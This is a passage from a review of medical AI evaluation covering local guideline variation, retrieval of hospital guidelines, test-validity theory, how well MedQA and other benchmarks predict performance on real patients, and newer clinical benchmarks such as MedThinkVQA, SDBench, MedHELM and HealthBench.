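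Further training can raise these scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven pathology models to treat images of matching tissue as alike despite different stains and scanners. Their scores ranged from 0.470 to 0.861 before this training and from 0.836 to 0.909 after it. The researchers used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the later scores may be slightly inflated. However, all seven models also improved on a separate set of cancer classification tasks.

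In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, even the best models lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Adding a small number of those institutions' slides to the training data closed much of the gap. Training on more varied images is a sensible remedy here because the correct reading is the same everywhere, but it can't settle a treatment question whose correct answer varies by hospital.

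### Two correct treatments for one pneumonia

Suppose two hospitals each see a 68-year-old with an opacity in the right lower lung, and both diagnose pneumonia of the same severity. They may prescribe different antibiotics because local resistance differs. To use invented figures, laboratory tests might show that the usual drug works against 95% of the bacteria from pneumonia patients at hospital A but only 75% at hospital B. Hospital A could then reasonably keep the usual drug while hospital B switched to another. A doctor who moved from A to B and kept prescribing the usual drug would be making a mistake, even though the patients and their X-rays looked the same.

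UK hospitals write their own guidelines partly for this reason. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, explain that these guidelines broadly follow NICE's national guidance but add local information. For example, they may recommend a first antibiotic that suits the local bacteria, or list whom to contact if a case needs discussion. Hospitals can also differ on follow-up, as one might book another X-ray itself while another leaves this to the patient's family doctor.

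National guidance varies too. *GP or ChatGPT?* compared language models with family doctors in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway on 24 written cases of possible infection, including pneumonia. The researchers had to prepare a separate treatment plan for each country, covering whether to give an antibiotic, which one and for how long.

A benchmark whose only reference answer follows one hospital's guideline would penalise a model for correctly following another's. Questions such as "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" avoid this problem because the answer for a given image is the same at both hospitals. Developers can therefore share image questions between hospitals and countries much more easily than treatment questions.

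### How far institutions disagree

*When Documents Disagree* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is a rare large comparison of local advice on organ transplantation. The researchers collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres, including 16 of the country's 20 largest programmes, and 1,115 questions from patient forums, hospital websites and similar sources. They used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to answer each question from each relevant handbook, or flag that the handbook didn't address it, and then to compare the answers in pairs.

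*Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) describes how the team repeated the exercise with a newer system built on the larger Qwen3-32B. The table covers only pairs in which both handbooks addressed the question.

| How the two answers compare | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation | 13.0% | 22.9% |
| Compatible, with different details | 66.0% | 57.3% |
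| Substantially different | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Directly opposed | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Pairs compared | 68,019 | 156,876 |

A substantial difference might be one centre allowing exercise six weeks after a transplant and another advising patients to wait eight to twelve weeks. Direct contradictions, such as whether a living donor may have an incompatible blood type, were very rare. In the run with the smaller model, monitoring and follow-up had the highest average rate of disagreement of any topic.

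The figure of one in five is rough because people don't always agree on what counts as a substantial difference. Two people who labelled 200 pairs from the newer run agreed with each other on 73.0%. The model agreed with one person on 76.5% of the pairs and with the other on 71.0%.

Some of the disagreement arises within a single centre. Pairs of handbooks that covered the same organ but came from different centres disagreed on about 16% of their shared answers on average. Pairs from the same centre that covered the same organ at different stages of care disagreed on about 10%. The second figure is based on only 25 pairs, but it suggests that a good deal of the variation reflects when the advice applies, not just which hospital wrote it. The handbooks are also written for patients, and the protocols that doctors follow may differ more or less.

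The handbooks left questions unaddressed far more often than they disagreed. Even in the newer run, the system reported in 73.6% of its answers that the handbook did not address the question. Some of those topics were outside a handbook's purpose, and the system may have overlooked some relevant passages. Still, a model that relies on one hospital's documents will often have to detect that they don't contain the answer.

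### Whose guidelines models follow by default

A doctor may also ask a model for advice without mentioning a guideline. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 30 vignettes about which brain or spine scan to order. In each, a US guideline conflicts with one from France, the UK, Canada or Europe as a whole. For suspected stroke, for example, US protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI.

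The main test covered three general models from early 2025: o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. When no guideline was named, each model followed the US recommendation in 27 of the 30 vignettes. When the vignettes were translated into French, the models still followed the US recommendation in 24 to 26 of them.

A model that follows US guidance isn't necessarily wrong when the doctor hasn't said where the hospital is. The next test was fairer because the prompt named the guideline to follow. The table shows how often the answers matched that guideline.

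| Model | US guideline, named only | Non-US guideline, named only | Non-US, with web search | Non-US, with the guideline as a PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 30% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 30% | 50% | 87% |

The models usually applied a non-US guideline correctly only when they were given its text, not just its name. They evidently didn't know the contents of many of these guidelines, or couldn't recall them reliably. Some of the improvement may have come from a difference in setup, because the team ran the web search and PDF tests on the companies' public websites and the other tests through their developer interfaces.

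The medical model MedGemma 1.5 did much worse. It followed a named non-US guideline in 1 of 30 vignettes and a named US guideline in 15. Its size, rather than its medical training, may explain this, since it has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek R1.

These percentages would overstate the problem in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately chose points on which guidelines conflict. US and European guidance presumably agrees on many other questions, and a model that knew only the US version would still answer those correctly.

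### Missing a rule or misapplying it

A model can get a question about a local rule wrong because it didn't know the rule or because it applied the rule badly. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) separates these causes by asking each question twice, first with a vignette alone and then with the same vignette plus the clause that contains the governing rule. Its 142 short vignettes cover Australian rules on drug subsidies, billing, vaccination and screening, urgent referral and doctors' legal duties. Epstein tested 28 models. Both versions of each question included an instruction to answer according to Australian rules.

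Because the patient and the question stay the same, a model that answers incorrectly without the clause and correctly with it was probably missing the rule. If it answers incorrectly both times, it failed even when given the rule. The table counts each model's two attempts at a question as one pair. It excludes questions where this comparison makes no sense and cases where the model declined to answer without the clause.

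| Vignette alone | With the clause | Interpretation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Knew the rule and applied it | 2,607 |
| Wrong | Right | Missing knowledge | 684 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Failure to apply the rule | 81 |
| Right | Wrong | The clause may have misled the model | 26 |

Missing knowledge therefore accounts for 684 of the 791 failures, or 86%. In one question, a medical practice wants to put patients' genuine Google reviews on its website. Australian law forbids this, with a maximum fine of 60,000 Australian dollars for an individual. Only 12 of the 28 models got both the ban and the fine right from the vignette alone, but all 28 did when they were also given the clause.

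That example also shows a weakness of the design, because the clause states the amount of the fine and a model only has to copy it. In 37 questions, the clause contained part of the answer word for word. On the remaining questions, missing knowledge still accounted for 81% of the failures, so copying can't explain most of the result. The two smallest groups in the table are less certain, because each is smaller than the 2.8% of results that changed when Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions.

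Without the clauses, newer models applied more of the rules correctly, but not all of them. Accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.1%, though Epstein accessed it differently. Drug subsidies were the hardest subject, averaging 56.0% across all models.

Many of the wrong answers were probably based on rules that used to be correct. Epstein looked for the source of 153 wrong answers that ten models gave in July 2026. Two-thirds matched old Australian rules, 22% matched rules from other countries, and 12% matched no rule that Epstein could find. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong without the clause, and 25 of them gave the previous recommendation. A larger model with the same out-of-date training data might make the same mistake.

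### Supplying the hospital's own document

If models mostly lack the local rule, a hospital can supply it along with the question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the infection guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals and gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

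With the guideline, the small model attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions, and another language model judged 162 of its answers (87%) fully correct. Without the guideline, it got 21 of 186 (11%) fully correct. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, got 92 of 200 (46%) without the guideline. The two models' scores without the guideline come from different sets of questions, but the guideline's advantage is too large for this to matter much. If the questions it declined count as failures, the small model still got 81% of all 200 right with the guideline, compared with GPT-5.4's 46% without it.

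"Correct" here means correct in Oxford. Some of the GPT-5.4 answers marked wrong may have been good advice for a hospital with different bacteria, so its 46% does not measure its general medical knowledge.

The Australian and neuroradiology results also support giving models the document. When given the exact clause, each of the 28 models in Epstein's study answered at least 90% of the questions in the comparison correctly, and the best made no errors. In an earlier test of ten of the models, web search alone raised accuracy to between 84% and 95%. A hospital is likely to improve answers to this kind of question more by supplying the right text than by switching to a slightly better model.

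But errors remained in every study. Of the small model's 186 answers in Oxford, 10 were wrong (roughly 5%) and 14 were only partly correct (roughly 8%). It did worse in complicated cases, such as patients with poor kidney function, which are among the cases where a doctor might most want help. In the neuroradiology study, the three general models still got 5% to 13% of answers wrong with the guideline attached, US and non-US guidelines combined.

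Some of these errors are failures to apply a rule. In one Australian question, the supplied clause allowed an exception in "exceptional circumstances", yet 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied. Errors can also arise in finding the rule. Epstein supplied the exact clause each question needed, but hospital software has to find it first. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* reports that the Oxford chatbot's performance depended partly on how well it found the relevant sections.

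The layout of hospital documents can make this harder. *Customizing GPT-4 for clinical information retrieval from standard operating procedures* (Muti, Löffler and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on ten procedures from a hospital in Dresden, most of which included tables or flowcharts. Medical staff judged 63% of its answers correct and 58% good enough for clinical use. Newer models probably read such documents better.

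One way to keep a model from distorting a guideline is to prevent it from rewriting the text. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) had models choose the numbers of the relevant lines, and a program then copied those lines from the guideline. The answer can't contain invented text, but the model can still choose the wrong lines or leave out an important one. At its best, this method recovered 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers.

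Copying from a document doesn't help if the document is out of date, whatever the method, and this can be hard to notice. Epstein used a 2017 article to write one reference answer, on how long to give preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. The Australian guideline had changed in 2020, so the benchmark initially marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer. An automated check that each source still contained the quoted sentence missed the problem, presumably because the old article hadn't changed. If a hospital's software retrieved that article, a model that would otherwise have answered correctly could give the wrong answer.

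The document may also not contain an answer. Eyre and colleagues included nine questions that the Oxford guidelines didn't cover, and the chatbot recognised this for only five of them. Nine questions is a small sample, but the Australian results were similar. On five vaccination questions for which the guideline makes no recommendation, 82% of the models' answers recommended something anyway, though the models answered without the guideline text. Since the transplant handbooks left so many questions unanswered, this could be a common source of bad advice.

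All of these tests of local rules used only text. The neuroradiology study asked which scan to order but showed the models no scans. The results don't show how often a model would read an image correctly and then follow the hospital's guideline. If a model identified pneumonia on 80% of the X-rays that show it (an invented figure) and then gave the right local treatment 87% of the time, it would get both steps right for only about 70% of those patients. Supplying the guideline would not help the 20% whose pneumonia it had missed, because nothing would prompt the model to look up the treatment.

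## Do benchmark scores predict performance on real patients?

Researchers have seldom tested whether a VLM's score on a benchmark such as VQA-RAD or PathVQA predicts how well it will do with a hospital's own patients. The most direct test of whether benchmark scores predict clinical performance used text questions and models that are now old. The models with the best exam scores were not the best on hospital cases, although a right answer to an exam question was a more useful sign than the researchers concluded. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of image benchmarks.

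### What makes a test valid

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their terms. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to check whether a test is valid.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome measured outside the test, called the criterion. To check it for ReXVQA, researchers could record the benchmark scores of 20 models and then measure how accurately each model reads the next 1,000 chest X-rays at a hospital. Even if every model did 20 points worse at the hospital, the benchmark would still help the hospital choose a model as long as the ranking stayed the same.

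Cronbach and Meehl warn that the criterion used to validate a test may be no better than the test itself. Radiologists' reports can have this problem, and they are also the source of ReXVQA's reference answers. A later CT scan or biopsy would be a better criterion, but not every patient has one.

Content validity is the degree to which test items represent the whole range of the work being tested. Developers establish it by defining that range and sampling from it systematically. Med-Gemini's test on lymph-node patches, for example, doesn't cover measuring the deposits of cancer or counting the affected nodes. The clinicians surveyed by Gu and colleagues rated VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA low on reasoning, which is also evidence about content validity.

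Construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure) matters most for abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as "skill in radiology". One way to check it is to compare groups that should differ in that ability. On a test of reading chest X-rays, radiologists should score higher than medical students, and models that receive the X-rays should score higher than a model that doesn't. ReXVQA fails the second comparison, because a text-only model got the highest score.

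Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats evidence about content and criteria as part of construct validity. He argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On this view, VQA-RAD is neither valid nor invalid in general. A high score on it might be fair evidence that a model can recognise an enlarged heart but poor evidence that it can manage heart failure.

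Messick describes two main threats to the interpretation of test scores. The test may be too narrow, as when a developer cites results on single CT slices as evidence of skill with whole scans. Or the scores may partly reflect something irrelevant, such as clues that let people answer without the skill being tested. Messick calls this "construct-irrelevant easiness", and the term fits image questions that a model can answer without the image.

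### The steps from a score to a clinical use

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out the whole argument that leads from a score to a use, then checking each step. Suppose a model scores 75% on VQA-RAD, and a hospital wants to use it to help the doctor on duty decide which patients need treatment for pneumonia tonight. The table applies Kane's four steps to this example.

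| Step | What the hospital assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 75% is a fair count of right answers | Radiologists' checks of the reference answers and the grading |
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on other questions of this kind | Results on new images, reworded questions and other answer formats |
| Extrapolation | Models that do well on these questions also do well on the hospital's patients | Several models' benchmark scores, compared with their accuracy on consecutive patients |
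| Decision | Patients get better treatment if the doctor has the model | A trial that compares doctors with and without it |

Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on the first two steps, some of it unfavourable. More than a tenth of the questions in an early ReXVQA sample had more than one correct option, and D'Cunha and colleagues found that some medical models' gains on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA did not carry over to new images. Even good evidence on these steps can't replace evidence on the other two, because scores on a benchmark with flawless reference answers might still not predict performance on real patients.

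### Exam questions matched to hospital cases

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether performance on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, extrapolates to real patients. They also reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks based on such exams. The experiment used no images, and its models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are several generations behind those of December 2026.

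The correct answer to each question the team used was a drug or a diagnosis. The team looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary, then searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten doctors' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the section on assessment and plan. Each exam question therefore had ten matching real cases. The main measure was

α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matched MedQA question)

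If α were 1, a model that answered a benchmark question correctly would also get all the matching cases right. The team found that α was not much higher than each model's overall accuracy on real cases, and concluded that a correct benchmark answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical decision.

This comparison understates the benchmark's value, because the overall accuracy already includes the cases that make up α. It is more informative to compare α with β, the model's accuracy on cases matched to questions that it got wrong. The paper doesn't give β, but we can work it out. If m is accuracy on MedQA and r is accuracy on real cases, then

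r = mα + (1 − m)β, so β = (r − mα) / (1 − m)

The formula assumes that every question has equal weight in r, which should be true if each has ten cases and the team scored all of them. For GPT-4, β is (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or about 0.26. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, and the others are the published figures.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | α | Implied β | α − β |
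|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

GPT-4's answers on MedQA barely predicted its performance on similar real cases. It got 29% of those cases right after a correct benchmark answer and 26% after a wrong one, a difference that rounding in the published figures could account for. For Llama 3, the figures were 56% and 39%, and four other models had gaps of 27 to 36 percentage points. Most of the models were therefore more likely to get similar real cases right after a correct answer, which is a better result for MedQA than Alaa and colleagues report. A correct answer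 was still a poor guarantee, since no model then got more than 56% of the matching cases right.

A hospital choosing between models also needs to know whether the model with the higher score will do better on patients. MedQA's results are much worse on this question. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on real cases, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on real cases. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.04, where 1 means they are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

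Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so MedQA could be a good guide to the order or a very misleading one. The result also depends heavily on GPT-4 and Llama 3. The correlation among the other five models is 0.46.

### How far to trust the matching

Two cases with the same answer code can differ greatly in difficulty. An exam question might describe a typical case of pneumonia, while the matching note describes a patient in intensive care with pneumonia and five other problems. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that the shared answer may not be the best measure of similarity. A model might also lose a mark for naming a different drug that would have worked equally well, because the reference answer for a real case is whatever the doctor wrote.

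MedQA is also multiple choice and the real cases weren't, so the change in format explains part of the drop in performance from exam to hospital. When the team increased the number of options in MedQA, every model's accuracy fell.

Guessing can also lower α. Suppose each MedQA question had four options and Llama 3 picked one at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer. It would score 54% if it worked out 39% of the answers and guessed another 15% correctly. More than a quarter of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which we wouldn't expect to predict success on real cases.

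GPT-4's results are especially hard to interpret because it often gave no answer to the real cases, and Alaa and colleagues don't say how often. If it declined a hypothetical 30% of them and the team counted these as errors, its accuracy on the cases it answered would be 40%, moving it from sixth place to third.

The paper's text and table also disagree about which model had the highest MedQA score. The text names GPT-4, but the table shows PMY MedLlama at 0.75 and GPT-4 at 0.71. The text also lists an eighth model that isn't in the table. These inconsistencies don't affect the calculations above, but they are a reason to treat the study as a proof of concept, which is how its researchers describe it.

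Differences between MedQA's questions and real notes may help explain the weak prediction. In a separate analysis, the team used software to identify the medical concepts in both, and sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical task. MedQA had a larger share of diagnostic questions and a smaller share of treatment questions than the notes. Its vignettes also contained far fewer concepts, because their writers had removed most of what wasn't needed for the answer.

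### Later tests with text

Newer models have the same difficulty applying knowledge to patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items at three levels, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Level | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of guidelines | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Standardised clinical scenarios | 0.292 | 0.658 |
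| Real-world laboratory scenarios | 0.182 | 0.447 |

All ten models got nearly full marks on the guideline questions, so those scores can hardly predict which model will do best on the real-world scenarios. The order of the models also changed from level to level. On the real-world scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant facts about the patient, but only 0.165 for matching those facts to evidence and 0.160 for making a recommendation. These scores came from an automated grader that agreed well with three physicians overall, but less well on how the models applied the evidence.

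*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer relationship between benchmarks. It compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 on three text benchmarks and on 100 *JAMA* cases. Correlations between the text benchmarks and the *JAMA* scores ranged from 0.932 to 0.995, with MedQA at 0.946. But three models can finish in only six orders, so agreement by chance is quite likely. The *JAMA* cases are also published vignettes, which are more like exam questions than hospital notes are.

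Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so in a study of models of very different sizes, VQA-RAD scores might predict accuracy on patients simply because both rise with size. Even a reliable correlation of this kind would be little help to a hospital choosing between two models of the same size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studies whether general text benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Psychologists often use a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. When researchers apply it to language models, the main "ability" it finds is often a proxy for model size. Kearns instead fitted a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, and these abilities determine its scores, with some measurement error. This predicted scores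 on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an earlier method based on size and performance trends. Researchers could use the same approach for medical image benchmarks, but Kearns had no patient data and tested only predictions of benchmark scores.

### The missing study of image benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also reviewed the papers, code and websites of 56 medical benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA, OmniMedVQA and PathMMU. Only one came with any data on whether its scores correlate with clinical performance, and that analysis was preliminary. Developers discussed the relationship in theory for about half of the rest and didn't mention it for the others.

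The review covered what developers had published about their own benchmarks, so it could have missed a later study by someone else that linked image-benchmark scores to accuracy on hospital patients. No such study seems to have appeared on arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers usually post this kind of work, but a medical journal may have published one. If none has, the extrapolation step for these benchmarks is untested, and their scores could be good or bad predictors.

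*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) contrasts models' high scores on a typical image benchmark with their results on Neural-MedBench, a smaller set of harder diagnostic tasks. With one attempt per task, MedGemma-27B, the best of the specialised models, got 30.0% of the simplest diagnoses right. With five attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, 50%. A high score on an easier test therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on a harder one. However, these results don't show that the easier test ranks the models wrongly, and neither test measures performance in a hospital.

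The set of 32 real clinical cases in *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) is the closest thing to a suitable criterion. Thirty-one of the cases include an image, usually an X-ray. The reference answers come from what happened to the patient, including what surgeons found when they operated. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 doctors reviewed the grades.

Seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, passed between 5 and 8 of the 32 cases (16% to 25%). These rates are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on ordinary patients, because the team picked cases it expected models to fail. One of the researchers works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases.

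Sharma and colleagues didn't compare these results with the systems' scores on other benchmarks. The comparison wouldn't have been very informative about whether those benchmarks rank the systems correctly, because the difference between the best and worst systems on the 32 cases could easily be chance. A useful study would need many more cases, a normal mix of easy and hard ones, and models that differ clearly in ability.

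Six of the scenarios appeared twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one, with the same patient and image. In 16 of the 42 pairs of results (38%), the system passed one version and failed the other. A multiple-choice score may therefore poorly predict how a model would answer a doctor's open question about the same image. But a single neck case accounts for 6 of the 16 differences, and each system answered each version only once, so some of the others may be random variation.

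### When people use the model

A model that does well on real cases by itself may still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 UK adults, again without images. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, imagined being the patient, and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

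The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, both alone and when talking with a participant, and how often it chose the right course of action alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
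| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model did worse still, naming a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time and choosing the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important details in 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and the conditions participants chose were right only slightly more often. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one model response advised emergency care and the other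 advised lying down in a dark room.

MedQA scores didn't predict these failures. The team selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score on them with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by another language model. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, but their results showed no relationship with those of real people on the same scenarios.

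*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to estimate how much of the drop a better benchmark could have revealed. It starts from the models' 95% accuracy in identifying conditions and changes one feature of the test at a time.

| Test | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
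| Patients' own description, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own description, whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The participant's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

A benchmark could include patients' own wording and whole conversations, which account for 31 of the 61 points. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so only a study with people can measure them. The split is approximate because changing the features in a different order would give each a different share, and the 30 points are the remainder.

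The participants in this experiment were healthy members of the public using models from 2024. Doctors should know better which details to give a model and how to judge its answer, but they don't always benefit from accurate AI either. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI assistance didn't help radiologists read chest X-rays better, although the AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists were with or without it. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers reconsidered their diagnoses after advice from a language model and preferred the notes written with its help. But they were no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

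## What would a benchmark of clinical questions have to contain?

A benchmark can give the model more of what a doctor would know, though it can't measure what doctors do with the model's advice. To test "Does this patient need treatment tonight, and with what?", a benchmark would have to include today's image, any earlier ones, the patient's history and the hospital's treatment rule. The right answer would also have to change when any of these changes. Several recent benchmarks supply some of this information.

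### Several images and scored steps

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the MedThinkVQA benchmark from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed online collection of radiology teaching cases. Each of the benchmark's 720 test cases has a short clinical history, an average of about eight images and five possible diagnoses. In 30.4% of the cases, the images come from different dates. The benchmark divides the work into three steps: describing each image, combining the descriptions into a summary and choosing a diagnosis.

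Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 57.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 at about 55%. Two clinicians, a radiologist and a surgeon, got 74 of 96 sampled cases right (77.1%).

The developers removed cases whose history named the diagnosis and cases that four text-only models all solved. The correct option was the longest in more than half of the cases, so they also dropped items to reduce this cue. GPT-5.2 still scored 36.5% without images, compared with 20% for guessing, and 52.9% with images at the same reasoning setting. The history therefore still provides much of the information needed to answer, so the score doesn't measure vision alone.

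Scoring the reasoning steps helps locate errors. Two experts checked 202 steps and found errors in 44, of which 34 involved misreading an image. When GPT-5 also received an expert's summary of the images, its accuracy on 200 cases rose by 42 points, nearly doubling. Some of that gain probably came from summaries that nearly state the diagnosis. In one case of a torn ureter, the summary describes the tear and mentions the stent used to treat it. When GPT-5 wrote its own descriptions or summaries first, its accuracy fell by 7.0 to 9.5 points.

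DrVD-Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, has 7,789 items that follow the stages of a diagnosis, from image quality through anatomy and lesions to the disease. Among 19 models available by mid-2025, HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B scored highest on diagnosis, with 59% compared with 24% for guessing.

The benchmark's most useful feature for testing clinical questions is a set of images from which the researchers digitally erased a lesion. On the CT items in this set, o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16%, both worse than guessing. On the CT diagnosis questions, they scored 52% and 71%, respectively. A model can evidently name a disease without reliably telling whether its visible sign is present.

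Testing in stages can also introduce errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48% of diagnoses right when the researchers asked each question separately, but 35% when its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out the patient's notes and the course of the disease.

### Asking for the missing facts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), from Microsoft, makes the model ask for facts that a vignette would supply. Its benchmark, SDBench, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The model chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. SDBench also estimates the cost of the tests.

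Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, guides a language model through these choices. It was about four times as accurate as experienced physicians, at a lower estimated cost, and it raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. But SDBench uses published cases of unusual disease, so these results give little evidence of how a model would handle a common pneumonia. The benchmark also works in text and ends with a diagnosis, so it doesn't test whether a model reads an X-ray correctly or asks about allergies before choosing a drug.

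### Tasks from clinical work

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) began with a list of 121 tasks from medical work, such as planning treatment, writing visit notes and assigning billing codes. The developers revised the list with 29 clinicians, then assembled 37 text benchmarks to cover it, including 12 new ones based on health records. This is a direct attempt at content validity, though 15 of the 22 groups of tasks have only one benchmark each.

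DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led the nine models in the published comparison, each winning 66% of head-to-head matchups. By February 2026, GPT-5 led the public ranking with 70.3%, according to Good Judgment Open (2026), a forecasting site. A win rate depends on which other models are included, so it doesn't measure how close the leader is to doing the work well. The average scores are more informative. They ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 out of 1 for clinical decisions and from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration.

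OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the models' replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For the 68-year-old, an invented rubric might give 5 points for asking about allergies and 5 for checking severity, and deduct 8 for prescribing amoxicillin without asking about allergies. A model that asked about allergies but didn't check severity would score 5 of the 10 available points, or 50%. This format can give credit for a sensible question, which multiple choice usually can't.

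In OpenAI's 2025 results, o3 scored 59.8% on HealthBench but only 31.6% on a harder subset. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access.

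OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and ran its own models on it, so independent results would be more convincing. The MedHELM paper argues that the original HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious answers, which a busy doctor may have good reason not to write. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which should reduce this problem.

The newest models still leave things out. In a test on long patient records in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the highest accuracy is 98.9% (GPT-6.2 Sol), but the highest completeness score is 64.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

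The table shows which parts of a clinical question each benchmark covers.

| Benchmark | Images | Patient's history | Treatment questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedThinkVQA | Yes, several per case | Yes, brief | No |
| DrVD-Bench | Yes | No | No |
| SDBench | No | Yes, if the model asks | No |
| MedHELM | No | Yes, in some tasks | Yes, in some tasks |
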